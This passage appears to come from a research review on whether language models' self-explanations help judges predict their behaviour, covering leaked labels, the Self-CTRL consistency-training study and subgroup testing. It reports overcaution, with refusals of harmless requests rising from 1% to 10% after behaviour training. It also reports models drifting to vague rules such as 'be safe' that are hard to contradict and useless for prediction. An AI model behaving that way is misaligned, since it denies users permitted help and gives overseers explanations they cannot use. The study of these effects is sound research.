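- On film reviews, the judges' predictions matched the true label almost every time, whatever explanation they received.
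- In a task with three medical professions, one method described dentists with words such as "teeth" and another with words such as "professor". The judges scored 71.2% with either.
- Explanations helped most on a dataset of emotions that are easy to confuse, where the judges could not easily find the answer themselves.

Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1" is an obvious remedy that makes judges learn what the classes mean, but it also lets an explanation score well just by revealing the hidden names. An "explanation" that did only this beat every real method.

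If judges ignore explanations, they make the same predictions as they would without them, and the measured gain shrinks towards zero. An explanation that would raise an attentive judge's accuracy by 20 points raises it by only 5 if the judge uses it a quarter of the time. Ignoring explanations therefore cannot have produced the gains that Mayne and colleagues found, and might have reduced them. It could in principle explain why Karvonen and colleagues found no gain, but their strongest judges did worse with the trained explanations, so those judges were using what they read.

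The positive results are more vulnerable to the related problem that an explanation may help a judge with the task without describing the particular model. The experiments with swapped explanations suggest that this accounts for most of the gain on tabular data and much of the gain on Wikipedia passages. Such help is still useful to someone who only wants to predict the model's answers, but less useful to an auditor, who needs to know where this model's answers differ from those others would give.

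Evidence that model judges can stand in for people is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about what an explanation implied almost as often as people agreed with one another. On StrategyQA, however, a model judge gave the same prediction as people only about 60% of the time. Poché and colleagues recommend using several judges, many cases that the model gets wrong, and tasks that judges cannot easily solve. They also recommend adding a deliberately uninformative explanation that leaks the answer. They did not test self-explanations or the largest models, so it is unclear how often stronger judges take the same shortcut.

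### Training a model to match its explanations

A false explanation can be corrected by changing either the explanation or the model. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, did both with Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They asked it to state its rule for handling a category of requests, such as those that encourage discrimination, and separately gave it requests from that category. Several copies of a language model, each told to reason from a different ethical theory, scored whether the response followed the stated rule. Training then rewarded the model for making its rules and responses consistent, by changing the rules, the responses or both.

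To test the results, another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, predicted whether Llama would refuse each of 400 new requests, with and without the rules. It also wrote requests that Llama should refuse according to its rules, to see whether Llama did.

| What training changed | Normalised gain from the rules | Refused when the rules implied it | Harmful requests that succeeded in a safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
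| Nothing | −9% | 36% | 15% |
| Explanations | 81% | 92% | Slightly fewer |
| Both | 66% | 91% | 3.5% |
| Behaviour | −29% | 62% | 0.5% |

Changing the explanations made them much more useful for predicting the model's behaviour. Training the behaviour made the model safer, but the rules remained so vague that they misled Gemini more than before. This training also increased refusals of ordinary, harmless requests from 1% to 10%. A version that rewarded good responses without mentioning any rule did slightly better on the second test, so the rules may have contributed little to the improvement from 36% to 62%.

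In the loan example, suppose a language model's stated rule is to approve everyone with an income of at least 40, but it rejects 60 self-employed applicants who don't meet a savings requirement. Explanation training would add the savings requirement to the stated rule, while behaviour training would make the model approve those 60 people. Either would make the stated rule accurate, but only explanation training would let the 60 applicants learn why they had been rejected. Whether behaviour training is desirable depends on how good the stated rule is. A rule against helping with violence is probably good enough to enforce, but a lender may have had good reason to require savings.

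Consistency alone is also too easy to achieve, since a model that claims to refuse everything, and does, is perfectly consistent. Pres and colleagues added a penalty for needless refusals, and found that without careful design, models tended to settle on rules such as "be safe", which are hard to contradict and useless for prediction.

A second experiment did not need model judges. The researchers trained a model to imitate 100 biased coins and asked it how often each came up heads. For ten coins left out of the consistency training, the agreement between the stated and actual frequencies (R², where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.24 to 0.64, so the model had become better at describing its own behaviour in cases it had not practised on.

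### Related questions and subgroups

None of these studies compares how well explanations work for named subgroups within a dataset in its main results, but some report results by topic. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, the normalised gain was 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

They also checked which changes between the two cases made a misleading explanation more likely. In the income data, a change in education raised this risk by 40% to 60%, while changes in sex, race or age made almost no difference. This is reassuring about one kind of hidden discrimination, but it concerns using an explanation from one group to predict answers about another, and does not show whether explanations are equally useful for women and men.

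Pres and colleagues' rules come closest to subgroup explanations, because each rule describes a whole category of requests. Consistency also improved in two categories left out of training, hate speech and requests involving vulnerable audiences. But Gemini predicted one response at a time, and the reported gains combine results from all ten categories.

Related questions are a poor substitute for a subgroup, because members of a subgroup can differ in most of their features. Each description in the income data has about nine features. A related case had to share at least seven of them with the original, but two part-time workers need to share only one. An explanation for a young part-time clerk with a master's degree could help predict the model's answer for every related case but not for an older part-time farmer.

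A better test would have the model explain its decision about one part-time worker, then draw the follow-up cases at random from all part-time workers. Judges would predict the model's answers with and without the explanation. The test would then be repeated for full-time workers. This would need more than the 1,000 pairs per dataset that Mayne and colleagues used, because a subgroup that made up a tenth of the data would supply only about 100 pairs. If explanations changed whether a judge was right in a fifth of those pairs, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points, nearly as large as the biggest gain Mayne and colleagues found for any model. Reducing it to 3 points would take about 850 pairs per subgroup.
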